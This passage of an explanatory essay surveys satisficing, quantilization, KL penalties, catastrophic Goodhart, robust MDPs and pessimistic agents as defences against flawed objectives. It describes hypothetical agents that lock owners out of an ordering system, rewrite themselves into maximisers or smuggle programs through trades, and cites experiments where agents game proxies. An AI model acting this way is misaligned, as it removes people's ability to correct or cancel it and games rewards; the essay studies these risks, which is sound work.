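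The argument is weaker when an ordinary plan already meets the target. Self-rewriting is then one of many acceptable plans, and the agent has no reason to choose it or avoid it. Several commenters made this point, and one suggested that the agent would prefer a plan that kept it satisfied in future. Armstrong had tried to design such an agent and found a flaw. If the agent's expected utility must never fall below the target again, the agent can blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the target, because no new information can then lower its estimate.

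One remedy is to give the agent a goal that determines which plan it chooses when several are acceptable. A commenter proposed a utility that is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Maximising the expected value of this utility maximises the probability of passing the threshold, which is the objective of the P-model. The commenter names no source, and Armstrong's post cites no earlier work on satisficing.

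For a capable agent, maximising the chance of reaching a target can be worse than leaving the choice between acceptable options undefined. Suppose ordering software must get six lamps onto the shelf by opening time. Ordering from the usual supplier has a 90 per cent chance of success, and most failures happen because someone changes or cancels the order. Also locking the owner and staff out of the ordering system raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. An agent that maximises the chance of success locks everyone out, because it can always gain by making the six lamps more certain, even though it gains nothing from a seventh.

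A plain satisficer that requires an 85 per cent chance accepts both plans and could choose either. If the owner raises the requirement to 95 per cent, only the lockout passes. A chance constraint could require that the owner remain able to cancel, but only a designer who had thought of lockouts would include it.

### Agents that aim at a range

A designer could also set an upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for agents in a Markov decision process that never visits the same state twice. The user chooses some quantities to measure and an *aspiration set*, the region where their expected totals should fall. The algorithm does not treat higher totals as better. For example, the user might ask for ten apples and oranges in total, at no more than €1 each.

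With a single quantity, the aspiration set is a range, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can still reach from each state and after each action.
2. In the current state, it picks one candidate action freely, by whatever criterion the designer likes. It also picks one candidate that can move the total downwards and one that can move it upwards.
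3. For each candidate, it shifts the target range by the smallest amount that brings it within reach after that action, and shrinks the range if it is too wide.
4. It gives each candidate a probability, so that the average of the shifted ranges lies inside the current target. The free candidate gets as much probability as this allows.
5. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes the next state, adjusts the range to fit what is reachable from there, and repeats.

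Suppose the agent has one order left to place and should order six lamps on average. If the free candidate is an order for eight and the downward candidate is an order for two, the agent orders eight with probability two-thirds and two with probability one-third. This gives the right average, although the agent never orders six. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest that designers also favour actions that keep the variance low.

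For d quantities, the algorithm replaces the lowest and highest totals with d + 1 reference policies. Their expected totals form the corners of a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, around a point in the aspiration set. The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets the target in expectation if the target is reachable and the agent's model of the world is correct. In simulations with up to eight quantities, the search for reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. These simulations tested how much computation the algorithm needs and did not measure safety.

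An upper limit alone would not stop the lockout. Suppose the owner asks for a probability of success between 85 and 95 per cent. An agent that always locks people out succeeds too often, but one that locks them out nine days out of ten and orders nothing on the tenth succeeds 89.9 per cent of the time, which is within the range. Whether the agent locks people out then depends on how it picks its free candidate.

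Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety. The agent could avoid states that would let it make its surroundings very unpredictable, or it could stay close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against optimising these safety criteria too, since the criteria could also be flawed, and suggest a random choice weighted towards safer actions. A lockout still has to count as unsafe under the safety criteria, but the criteria conflict less with the task because the agent doesn't need the highest possible task score.

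The paper cites Simon's 1956 article. It also describes a special case in which the quantities are events, and the user wants each good event to have a probability of at least α and each bad event a probability of at most β. These are chance constraints, but the paper does not cite Charnes and Cooper.

### Satisficing early in training

Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, uses satisficing to make reinforcement learning more stable. In the standard method, Q-learning, a program estimates the value of each action partly from the highest estimated value available in the next state. The optimizer's curse inflates this value, and the inflation spreads from state to state. Sat-EnQ replaces that highest value with

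min{ max Q(s′, a′), B(s′) + m }

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next state s′, B(s′) is a baseline that tracks the returns the program has achieved from that state, and m is a small margin. Çiftçi cites Simon's 1955 paper and compares the baseline to an aspiration level that rises with achievement.

The method trains four small networks this way, combines them into a larger one, and then trains the larger network with an ordinary maximising method. On CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a cart, it averaged a return of 354, against 249 for standard deep Q-learning. None of its ten runs failed badly, while half of the standard method's did. On Acrobot, where the program must swing up a jointed arm and gets almost no reward until it succeeds, all of the method's runs finished with the lowest possible score, while the standard method succeeded 95 per cent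 of the time. According to Çiftçi, the cautious estimates discouraged the exploration needed to find a rare reward.

It is not entirely clear what produced the gains, because the paper's text describes an extra penalty that keeps value estimates from exceeding the threshold, but the printed formula penalises estimates below it. The method also doesn't protect against a flawed reward, because its final stage maximises the reward as usual.

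### Who sets the threshold?

In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the house seller. Each day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and waiting for later ones. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

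In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz describes how people adjust their standard for "good enough" both up and down. A house-hunter who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that the standard was too low and keep looking, while one who has had two bad weeks may settle for less. Schmidtz adds that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations, which can stop them from appreciating how well their lives are going.

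The same drift could defeat the purpose of satisficing in AI. If an agent raises its target on a proxy after each success, it moves towards the scores that a maximiser would have sought from the start. A fixed target avoids this, but the designer has to choose it in advance. A target slightly too high can rule out every ordinary plan, as the 95 per cent requirement did.

An older objection is that satisficing is only maximising with the cost of the search included. Simon conceded that one could calculate the optimal length of a search if the costs and payoffs were known and measurable in the same units, but replied that people generally don't know them. Schmidtz argues that the two rules require different information even when they stop at the same option. A satisficer needs to know only whether the current option is good enough, whereas an optimiser must also estimate the chance of finding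 something better. He mentions a colleague who listed the features he wanted in a house, resolved to buy the first that had 85 per cent of them, and bought the first house he saw because it met that threshold.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes sense when choosing a house because it leaves time for the rest of life, so it can serve a wider aim of doing as well as possible. *We Are Optimizers* accepts this but denies that satisficing can be rational when a better option is equally easy to take. In its example, a seller has five offers open at once, each 20 per cent higher than the one before, and only the price matters. If the seller takes the fourth offer out of friendship with the buyer, friendship has value too, and the fourth offer may be the best one.

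That example assumes that price and value are perfectly proportional. A proxy objective is not perfectly proportional to the true one, so someone who wants the best true outcome can have good reason to refuse the highest score. If the proxy's errors are random and equally large, however, the highest score is still the best choice. Stopping early helps when the proxy goes wrong at the top of its range, but the designer needs to know roughly where that begins. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in their experiments because they had a gold reward to compare with the proxy. A designer who has only the proxy can't make that comparison.

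## Is choosing at random from the top few per cent a new idea?

A designer who can't tell where a proxy starts to go wrong may still know what people usually do. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the *quantilizer* to use that knowledge. It needs a proxy objective, a fraction q and a *base distribution*, a distribution over actions that the designer considers fairly safe. The agent ranks actions by their proxy score and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser.

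If a larger stock always sells very slightly more lamps, the ordering software that maximises lamp sales would order every lamp the supplier has. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 instead chooses at random from the largest 1 per cent of the orders that staff would place. About one staff order in 10,000 is a typing slip for a thousand lamps. These slips are the largest orders and make up about one hundredth of the top 1 per cent, so the quantilizer orders a thousand lamps about one time in 100. Otherwise, it places one of the larger orders that staff place on purpose.

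Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. For actions in the top fraction, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and for the rest it is zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost, some harm that the proxy leaves out. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

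The designer doesn't need to know c. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and the typing slip reaches that limit.

Taylor also proved that no other agent gets a higher proxy score under this bound. For the bound to hold for every possible hidden cost, each action a can have a probability of at most γ(a)/q, because all the cost could lie on an action that exceeded this maximum. The quantilizer gets the highest average score by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

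The ceiling also addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. As MIRI notes, maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If staff would lock the owner out of the ordering system once in a million orders, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000 orders, however much a lockout would raise its score.

A smaller q raises the proxy score but loosens the bound. Suppose the scores of base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the hidden cost averages half a point. The quantilizer's average proxy score is 100 − 50q, so its true value is at least 100 − 50q − 0.5/q. This guaranteed minimum is 90 points with q = 0.1, but only 49.5 with q = 0.01, the same as for pure imitation. To find the best q, the designer needs a rough estimate of the average hidden cost. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which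 also analyses quantilizing agents, takes the agent's threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could adjust it through experience.

### Where the guarantee holds

Taylor's argument assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also considers cases where it can be beneficial. Carey defines true performance as the proxy score U(a) plus a hidden reward I(a), which can be positive or negative, and assumes that people's demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, have an average hidden reward of at least −k. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how positive and how negative the hidden reward can be.

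| Limits on the hidden reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed true performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_γ[U] − k |
| None | Imitator | E_γ[U] − k |

The quantilizer loses its guarantee in the last case because large harms and large benefits can cancel out in the demonstrations. Suppose half of the staff's orders do a hidden £1,000 of good and the other half do a hidden £1,000 of harm. The average effect is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful orders score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those. Taylor had raised the same problem, noting that ordinary human actions may have large long-run effects in both directions.

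Carey's analysis also counts against the common practice of maximising a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies, an agent that does this chooses one exact value. Any exact value has probability zero under the base distribution, so there is no limit on the harm that the proxy misses.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. For each quantilizer, a neural network learned to copy only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

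- In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The maximiser trapped the ball.

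The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true score in all three tasks, but did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of these was Video Pinball, which in theory was the most promising task because it is the only one whose hidden reward has an upper limit. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is too generous.

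Carey suggests that theory and practice may differ because the quantilizers have only a sample of the base distribution and copy it imperfectly. The top 1 per cent of the sample is also very small, at about four of the 380 pinball games and 38 of the 3,835 Hopper attempts.

According to Carey, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) independently rediscovered quantilization in a robotics paper, *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*. They trained a neural network to predict how a simulated arm would move, then used the predictions to plan. Such a planner tends to pick movements that look good only because the network predicts them wrongly, so they trained another network to generate movements similar to those in the training data and let the planner search only among these.

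Mishra and colleagues' work resembles Taylor's more in purpose than in method. They worried about the same kind of error and also kept the agent close to familiar behaviour, but their planner searches for the highest-scoring movement it can find. It does not draw at random from a top fraction, so the 1/q bound does not apply.

### The top n per cent of designs

Engineers were already settling for the top few per cent in 1992, when Y. C. Ho of Harvard and two colleagues proposed *ordinal optimisation*. They worked on systems such as factories and communication networks, where a designer often has to simulate each design to find out how well it performs. For example, the designer might have to decide how many jobs a server should handle at each of ten queues before moving on to the next. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*,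 compare trying to pick the single best design in such problems to "hitting one speeding bullet with another", because there may be an enormous number of designs with no useful structure, and short simulations give very noisy results.

In ordinal optimisation, the designer accepts any design in the top n per cent instead of only the best, and selects a group of candidates instead of one. A random sample of 1,000 designs is almost certain to include at least one from the top 5 per cent, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³.

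The designer then has to decide how many of the 1,000 to select for closer study. Lau and Ho base this on the *alignment probability*, the chance that at least k of the s selected designs are among the g best in the sample. ("Alignment" here means overlap between two sets and has nothing to do with AI alignment.) If the designer selects blindly from N designs,

P(at least k) = Σ_{i ≥ k} C(g, i) × C(N − g, s − i) / C(N, s)

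where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n, and i runs up to the smaller of g and s. If a designer picks 67 of 1,000 designs blindly, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is among the best 67. Lau and Ho compare this to the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

Even a crude simulation reduces the number of designs a designer must pick to be 95 per cent sure of including one of the best 50. A designer who picks blindly needs about 59. One who picks the top designs as ranked by a noisy score needs about 19, according to the formula that Lau and Ho fitted to their simulations. This figure assumes that the true values are evenly spread and that the score's errors span a range as wide as the true values.

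The procedure looks like a quantilizer with all designs equally likely in its base distribution, but the purpose of ordinal optimisation is to save computing time. The designer can then study the selected designs closely and choose the best. A quantilizer's protection depends on a random draw, so this final search would undo it if the proxy were flawed. Lau and Ho also assume that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every design, so a terrible design has no special tendency to look good. Taylor's bound, by contrast, holds even if the errors occur where they do the most damage.

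Lau and Ho point out that in a space of 10¹⁰ designs, a design in the top 1 per cent may still rank 10⁸ places below the best. When good designs are extremely rare, a design in the top 1 per cent may not be very satisfactory.

Quantilizers have the same weakness, because they limit the probability of useful actions as well as harmful ones. If people would find a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million.

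### The same ceiling in finance

Financial risk theory has a closer match to Taylor's mathematics. Banks have widely used *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 5 per cent, of exceeding. If a portfolio has a 2 per cent chance of losing £100,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk at the 5 per cent level is zero. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev developed around 2000, is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is £40,000 for this portfolio.

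Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, gives an equivalent definition. Let q be the size of the tail, here 0.05, and let X be the loss. Consider every distribution P that makes no outcome more than 1/q times likelier than it is under the original distribution γ. CVaR is the highest average loss under any of these:

CVaR(X) = max E_P[X], over all P with P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a

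This is the same ceiling as Taylor's. If X is the proxy score, the distribution that reaches the maximum gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as their ceilings allow, so it is the quantilizer. Its average proxy score therefore equals the CVaR of the proxy score under the base distribution.

If X is the hidden cost, the quantilizer is one of the distributions that the definition allows, so its expected hidden cost can't exceed the CVaR, the average hidden cost over the worst fraction q of base actions. This bound is never looser than Taylor's and can be much tighter. If every order that staff place has a hidden cost of £1, Taylor's bound for q = 0.01 is £100, while the CVaR bound is £1. For the typing slip, the two bounds are equal.

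A bank uses the ceiling to calculate how much it could lose if the probabilities of different outcomes shifted against it, whereas a quantilizer shifts the probabilities itself, and the ceiling limits the damage this can do.

Carey's paper cites no work on ordinal optimisation or CVaR, and describes quantilization as the first formal proposal for dealing with agents that exploit a flawed objective. But Ho's group had already been selecting from the top n per cent, and risk theorists had already been using quantilization's ceiling on probabilities. Taylor's contribution seems to have been using a random draw to protect against a mistaken objective.

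### Penalties instead of ceilings

A designer can also charge an agent for departing from the base distribution. The usual measure is the KL divergence, also called relative entropy:

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/γ(a))

In 2006 the control theorist Emanuel Todorov showed that some control problems become much easier when the cost of acting is the KL divergence between how the system behaves with and without control. The equation for the best achievable value then becomes linear. Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they train against a reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as

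maximise E_P[U] − β × KL(P‖γ)

Here γ is the model before this training, U is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from γ. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. When the maximum exists, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β). Rockafellar shows that this penalty and CVaR belong to the same mathematical family. Both are defined over alternatives to γ, but the penalty grows with a distribution's distance from γ, while CVaR excludes any distribution that exceeds the ceiling.

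A KL limit is much weaker than a ceiling, because it restricts the average log ratio, not the largest ratio. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) = 4.6 from its base distribution. In the lamp shop, a policy with the same divergence could order a thousand lamps 57 per cent of the time, whereas the quantilizer does so 1 per cent of the time.

Best-of-n sampling comes much closer to quantilization. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most n times its base probability. The expected hidden cost therefore grows at most n-fold, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. For normally distributed scores, the best of 100 answers averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the 0.01-quantilizer's answer averages 2.67. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than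 a practical design, but best-of-n is easy to build and nearly equivalent.

The guarantee is weak when n is large. The biggest samples in Gao and colleagues' experiments had 60,000 answers, and at that size the guarantee allows hidden harm to grow 60,000-fold. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the sampling setting with the highest true reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

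Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Personal wealth is distributed this way. Suppose that, before training, the proxy overrates a language model's answer by more than t points with probability 1/t². A trained model can gain at least 10 points of proxy reward on average by behaving as before 99 per cent of the time and otherwise giving an answer overrated by more than 1,000 points. This raises the probability of such answers from one in a million to one in 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08.

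If the answers are overrated by more than a million points, the model needs to give them only once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. There is no limit to this, so a model can earn any amount of proxy reward while hardly differing from the original.

Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, by which they mean that the trained model's answers are, on average, no better than the original model's. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, the trick fails because extreme answers are so rare that the penalty for making them more likely outweighs the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the answers' true quality, and quality has no upper limit, developers can make the average quality as high as they like by relaxing the penalty.

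A quantilizer can't use this trick, because with q = 0.01 it can raise the probability of the million-point answers from one in 10¹² to at most one in 10¹⁰. But heavy tails still make a very small q pointless. In another of the paper's theorems, an agent picks at random from all actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the chosen actions falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every action above a very high threshold is there due to a large error.

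Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were less clear.

They also searched for strings that the larger model rated unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-rated string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Later reward models may differ, and the assumption that errors are independent of quality seems to fail in practice. Developers can rule out the trick by capping the reward.

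### Many choices in a row

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, and an agent that quantilizes each of several choices separately can far exceed it. In Taylor's example, an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, and the base distribution treats all pairs as equally likely. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes the pair as a whole picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each number separately picks two numbers of at least 0.875, and such pairs make up only 1/64 of the total. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, choosing the numbers separately multiplies the expected cost by 64, while choosing them together multiplies it by 8.

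Over T separate choices, the limit becomes (1/q)ᵀ. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records these trades as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs the record as software. With q = 0.5, no trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the agent could write any program that fits in a million bits.

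If the total harm from a series of choices is the sum of the harm from each, it grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The trading example breaks this assumption because the pattern of trades is dangerous even though no single trade does any harm. The agent could instead quantilize whole plans, but then a single factor of 1/q applies to the entire plan, which may allow very little improvement on the base distribution in a long task.

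Some search algorithms are designed to use this compounding. The *cross-entropy method*, which engineers use to find good controllers, samples candidate solutions, keeps the top few per cent, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. If each fit is exact, keeping the top 10 per cent three times selects the top 0.1 per cent of the original distribution.

Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) found in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when evaluations are noisy, the cross-entropy method favours solutions that sometimes score very highly over those with the best average. Suppose half the candidates always score 50, and the other half score 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The risky candidates average only 20, but the top 10 per cent of results will consist almost entirely of risky candidates that happened to score 100.

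Some people might deliberately compare uncertain options by their median or another quantile instead of their average. *Quantile Maximization*, a decision theory paper, studies people who choose this way. Carey's version of the quantilizer ranked individual demonstrations by the score each achieved, so luck could affect which ones the network copied. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this effect because it ranks actions by expected score.

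### Choosing the base distribution

These guarantees are all relative to the base distribution, and MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on how the designer specifies that distribution. An obvious choice is a model that imitates people, but a very accurate model may predict a person's next action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more variety, but some of it comes from the model's mistakes rather than from what people would do.

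Language models produce varied answers, but they have learned from fiction as well as from accounts of sensible behaviour. If a model's answer to a request is dangerous one time in 1,000, and the reward model rates the dangerous answers highest, the highest-rated of 100 samples is dangerous almost one time in ten.

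## Does assuming the worst make an agent cautious?

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. A designer who has no trusted distribution could instead build a *pessimistic agent*, which picks the action with the best worst-case result across all the models of the world it still finds plausible. This is the maximin rule, which led the lamp shop's owner to stock either two lamps or six, depending on how rare busy days might be.

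### From Wald to the maximin axioms

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin into a general decision rule, which he named minimax because he worked with losses. In his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, he called it "a reasonable solution" when no prior distribution exists or the prior is unknown, as Barlevy (2009) recounts in *Policymaking under uncertainty*.

Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's theory in 1951, thought the rule far too pessimistic. He objected that people who follow it may have to ignore evidence, however much they could have. Suppose the share of busy days is between 10 and 60 per cent, and the owner can pay £1 a day for a survey that reveals the true share. In the worst case the share is 10 per cent, and the owner stocks two lamps and earns £8, or £7 after paying for the survey. The owner can be sure of £8 without the survey, so an owner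 who follows maximin won't buy it. Yet if the share is 60 per cent, the survey would raise the daily profit from £8 to £15.

Savage suggested using *regret* instead, the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned under the same model. At 10 per cent, restocking to six earns £2 less than restocking to two. At 60 per cent, restocking to two earns £8 less than restocking to six. The largest regrets for restocking to two, four and six are £8, £4 and £2 respectively, so *minimax regret* selects six. An owner following this rule would also buy the survey, which never costs them more than £1.

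Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose lamp A earns £6 if fashions stay the same and £3 if they change, while lamp B earns £3 and £5. A's largest regret is £2 and B's is £3, so the owner stocks A. A supplier then offers lamp C, which earns nothing if fashions stay the same and £9 if they change. The largest regret is now £6 for A, £4 for B and £6 for C, so the owner switches from A to B.

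Savage had derived the rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about consistent choice. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did the same for maximin in 1989. They wanted to allow for a preference that Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

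Gilboa and Schmeidler changed the usual axioms in two ways. Ordinarily, someone who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with any third gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third gamble is a sure thing. They also added *uncertainty aversion*, which means that a person who is indifferent between two gambles must like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. A coin toss between betting on red and betting on black wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it removes the uncertainty. Together with some standard requirements, these axioms imply that the person chooses x to

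maximise min E_P[u(x)], over all P in C

where u is a utility function and C is a set of probability distributions.

Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains why this does not justify maximin. The theorem shows that a coherent person could choose this way, but there is little evidence that people's preferences satisfy all the axioms. The set C also comes from the person's preferences, so the theorem does not imply that an engineer who has assembled a set of models that fit the data should plan for the worst of them.

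Sometimes the set of possibilities is obvious. In 1956 Bellman asked how a hiker should search for a straight road one mile away after forgetting its direction. The possibilities are all the directions in which the road could lie. Walking out a mile and then following a circle around the starting point could take 7.28 miles. John Isbell found the path with the shortest worst case, 6.40 miles. Other paths are shorter on average if every direction is equally likely. In most economic applications, however, Barlevy notes that someone has to choose which models to include, and that changing the set often changes the recommended policy.

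### Worst cases in a Markov decision process

Operations researchers needed worst-case methods because they estimate the transition probabilities of Markov decision processes from limited data, and small errors can make a policy perform very badly. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Research on it became active after Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to compute good policies efficiently.

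In a *robust MDP*, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward. This is like a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent called nature then picks the worst probabilities in the set. Most work on robust MDPs uses this maximin criterion, though *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) looks for low regret instead.

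For an arbitrary set, Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no one knows a fast method. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard. The best policy may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. Without memory it can do no better than toss a coin every time, but with memory it can try one action and then repeat or avoid it.

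The usual way out is *rectangularity*, the assumption that nature can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. (A weaker version lets nature choose separately only for each state.) Bellman's method for ordinary MDPs works because the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Rectangularity gives nature the same freedom, so one can work backwards from the end of the problem with

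V(s) = max_a min_p Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

where p ranges over the plausible probabilities for action a in state s, and V(s) is the best worst-case reward from s onwards. In a conference version of their paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui found a way to define the sets so that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

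Iyengar took the idea of rectangularity from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who had extended Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory to decisions over time. In the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), he calls rectangularity a kind of independence assumption and warns that it is "not always appropriate".

Assuming the worst can badly overstate risk when a single unknown affects several states. Suppose the lamp shop sells cheap lamps in the morning, which only tourists buy, and expensive ones in the afternoon, which only locals buy. It earns £100 times the share of tourists in the morning and £100 times the share of locals in the afternoon. Tourists make up the same share of customers all day, but the owner knows only that this share is between 20 and 80 per cent. The shop is still certain to earn £100 a day, because the two shares add up to 100 per cent. But a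 rectangular model lets the share vary independently between morning and afternoon. It therefore allows 20 per cent tourists in the morning and 20 per cent locals in the afternoon, which gives a worst case of £40.

Even when the errors in different states are independent, they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) therefore limits the number of states in which the planner's best estimates can be wrong. If each of 100 states has a 5 per cent chance of such an error, the paper's formula gives a 99 per cent probability that no more than 13 have one, whereas a rectangular planner would prepare for errors in all 100.

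If nature must pick these states in advance, the problem becomes NP-hard again. In another version, nature can depart from the estimates only a certain number of times during the process, and the agent notices each departure. Mannor and colleagues solve this version by adding a count of the remaining departures to the state.

In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément account for common causes by building all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that methods that learn uncertainty sets from data still typically treat these probabilities as independent, even though they often depend on the same hidden quantities.

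### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters its designers have not thought of. The agent has a large collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The collection could include every model a computer can run. The agent also has a *mentor*, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following.

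1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95 per cent.
3. It finds the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over the models ν in this set, where V is the expected discounted reward.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its policy.

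Operations researchers had already combined steps 2 and 3 in a similar way. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use past observations to build a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, then choose the policy with the best worst case over that region.

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They give no time limit for either result. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a computer can recognise E without needing much more time or memory than the world-models use. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

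1 − (1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the initial probability of the "doom" model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter write w(E) as the probability of the true model times a constant that depends on E.

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the doom model from the true one, so the doom model stays plausible for as long as the true one does. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the agent's set, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. Since no reward is lower than zero, the agent either prefers another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

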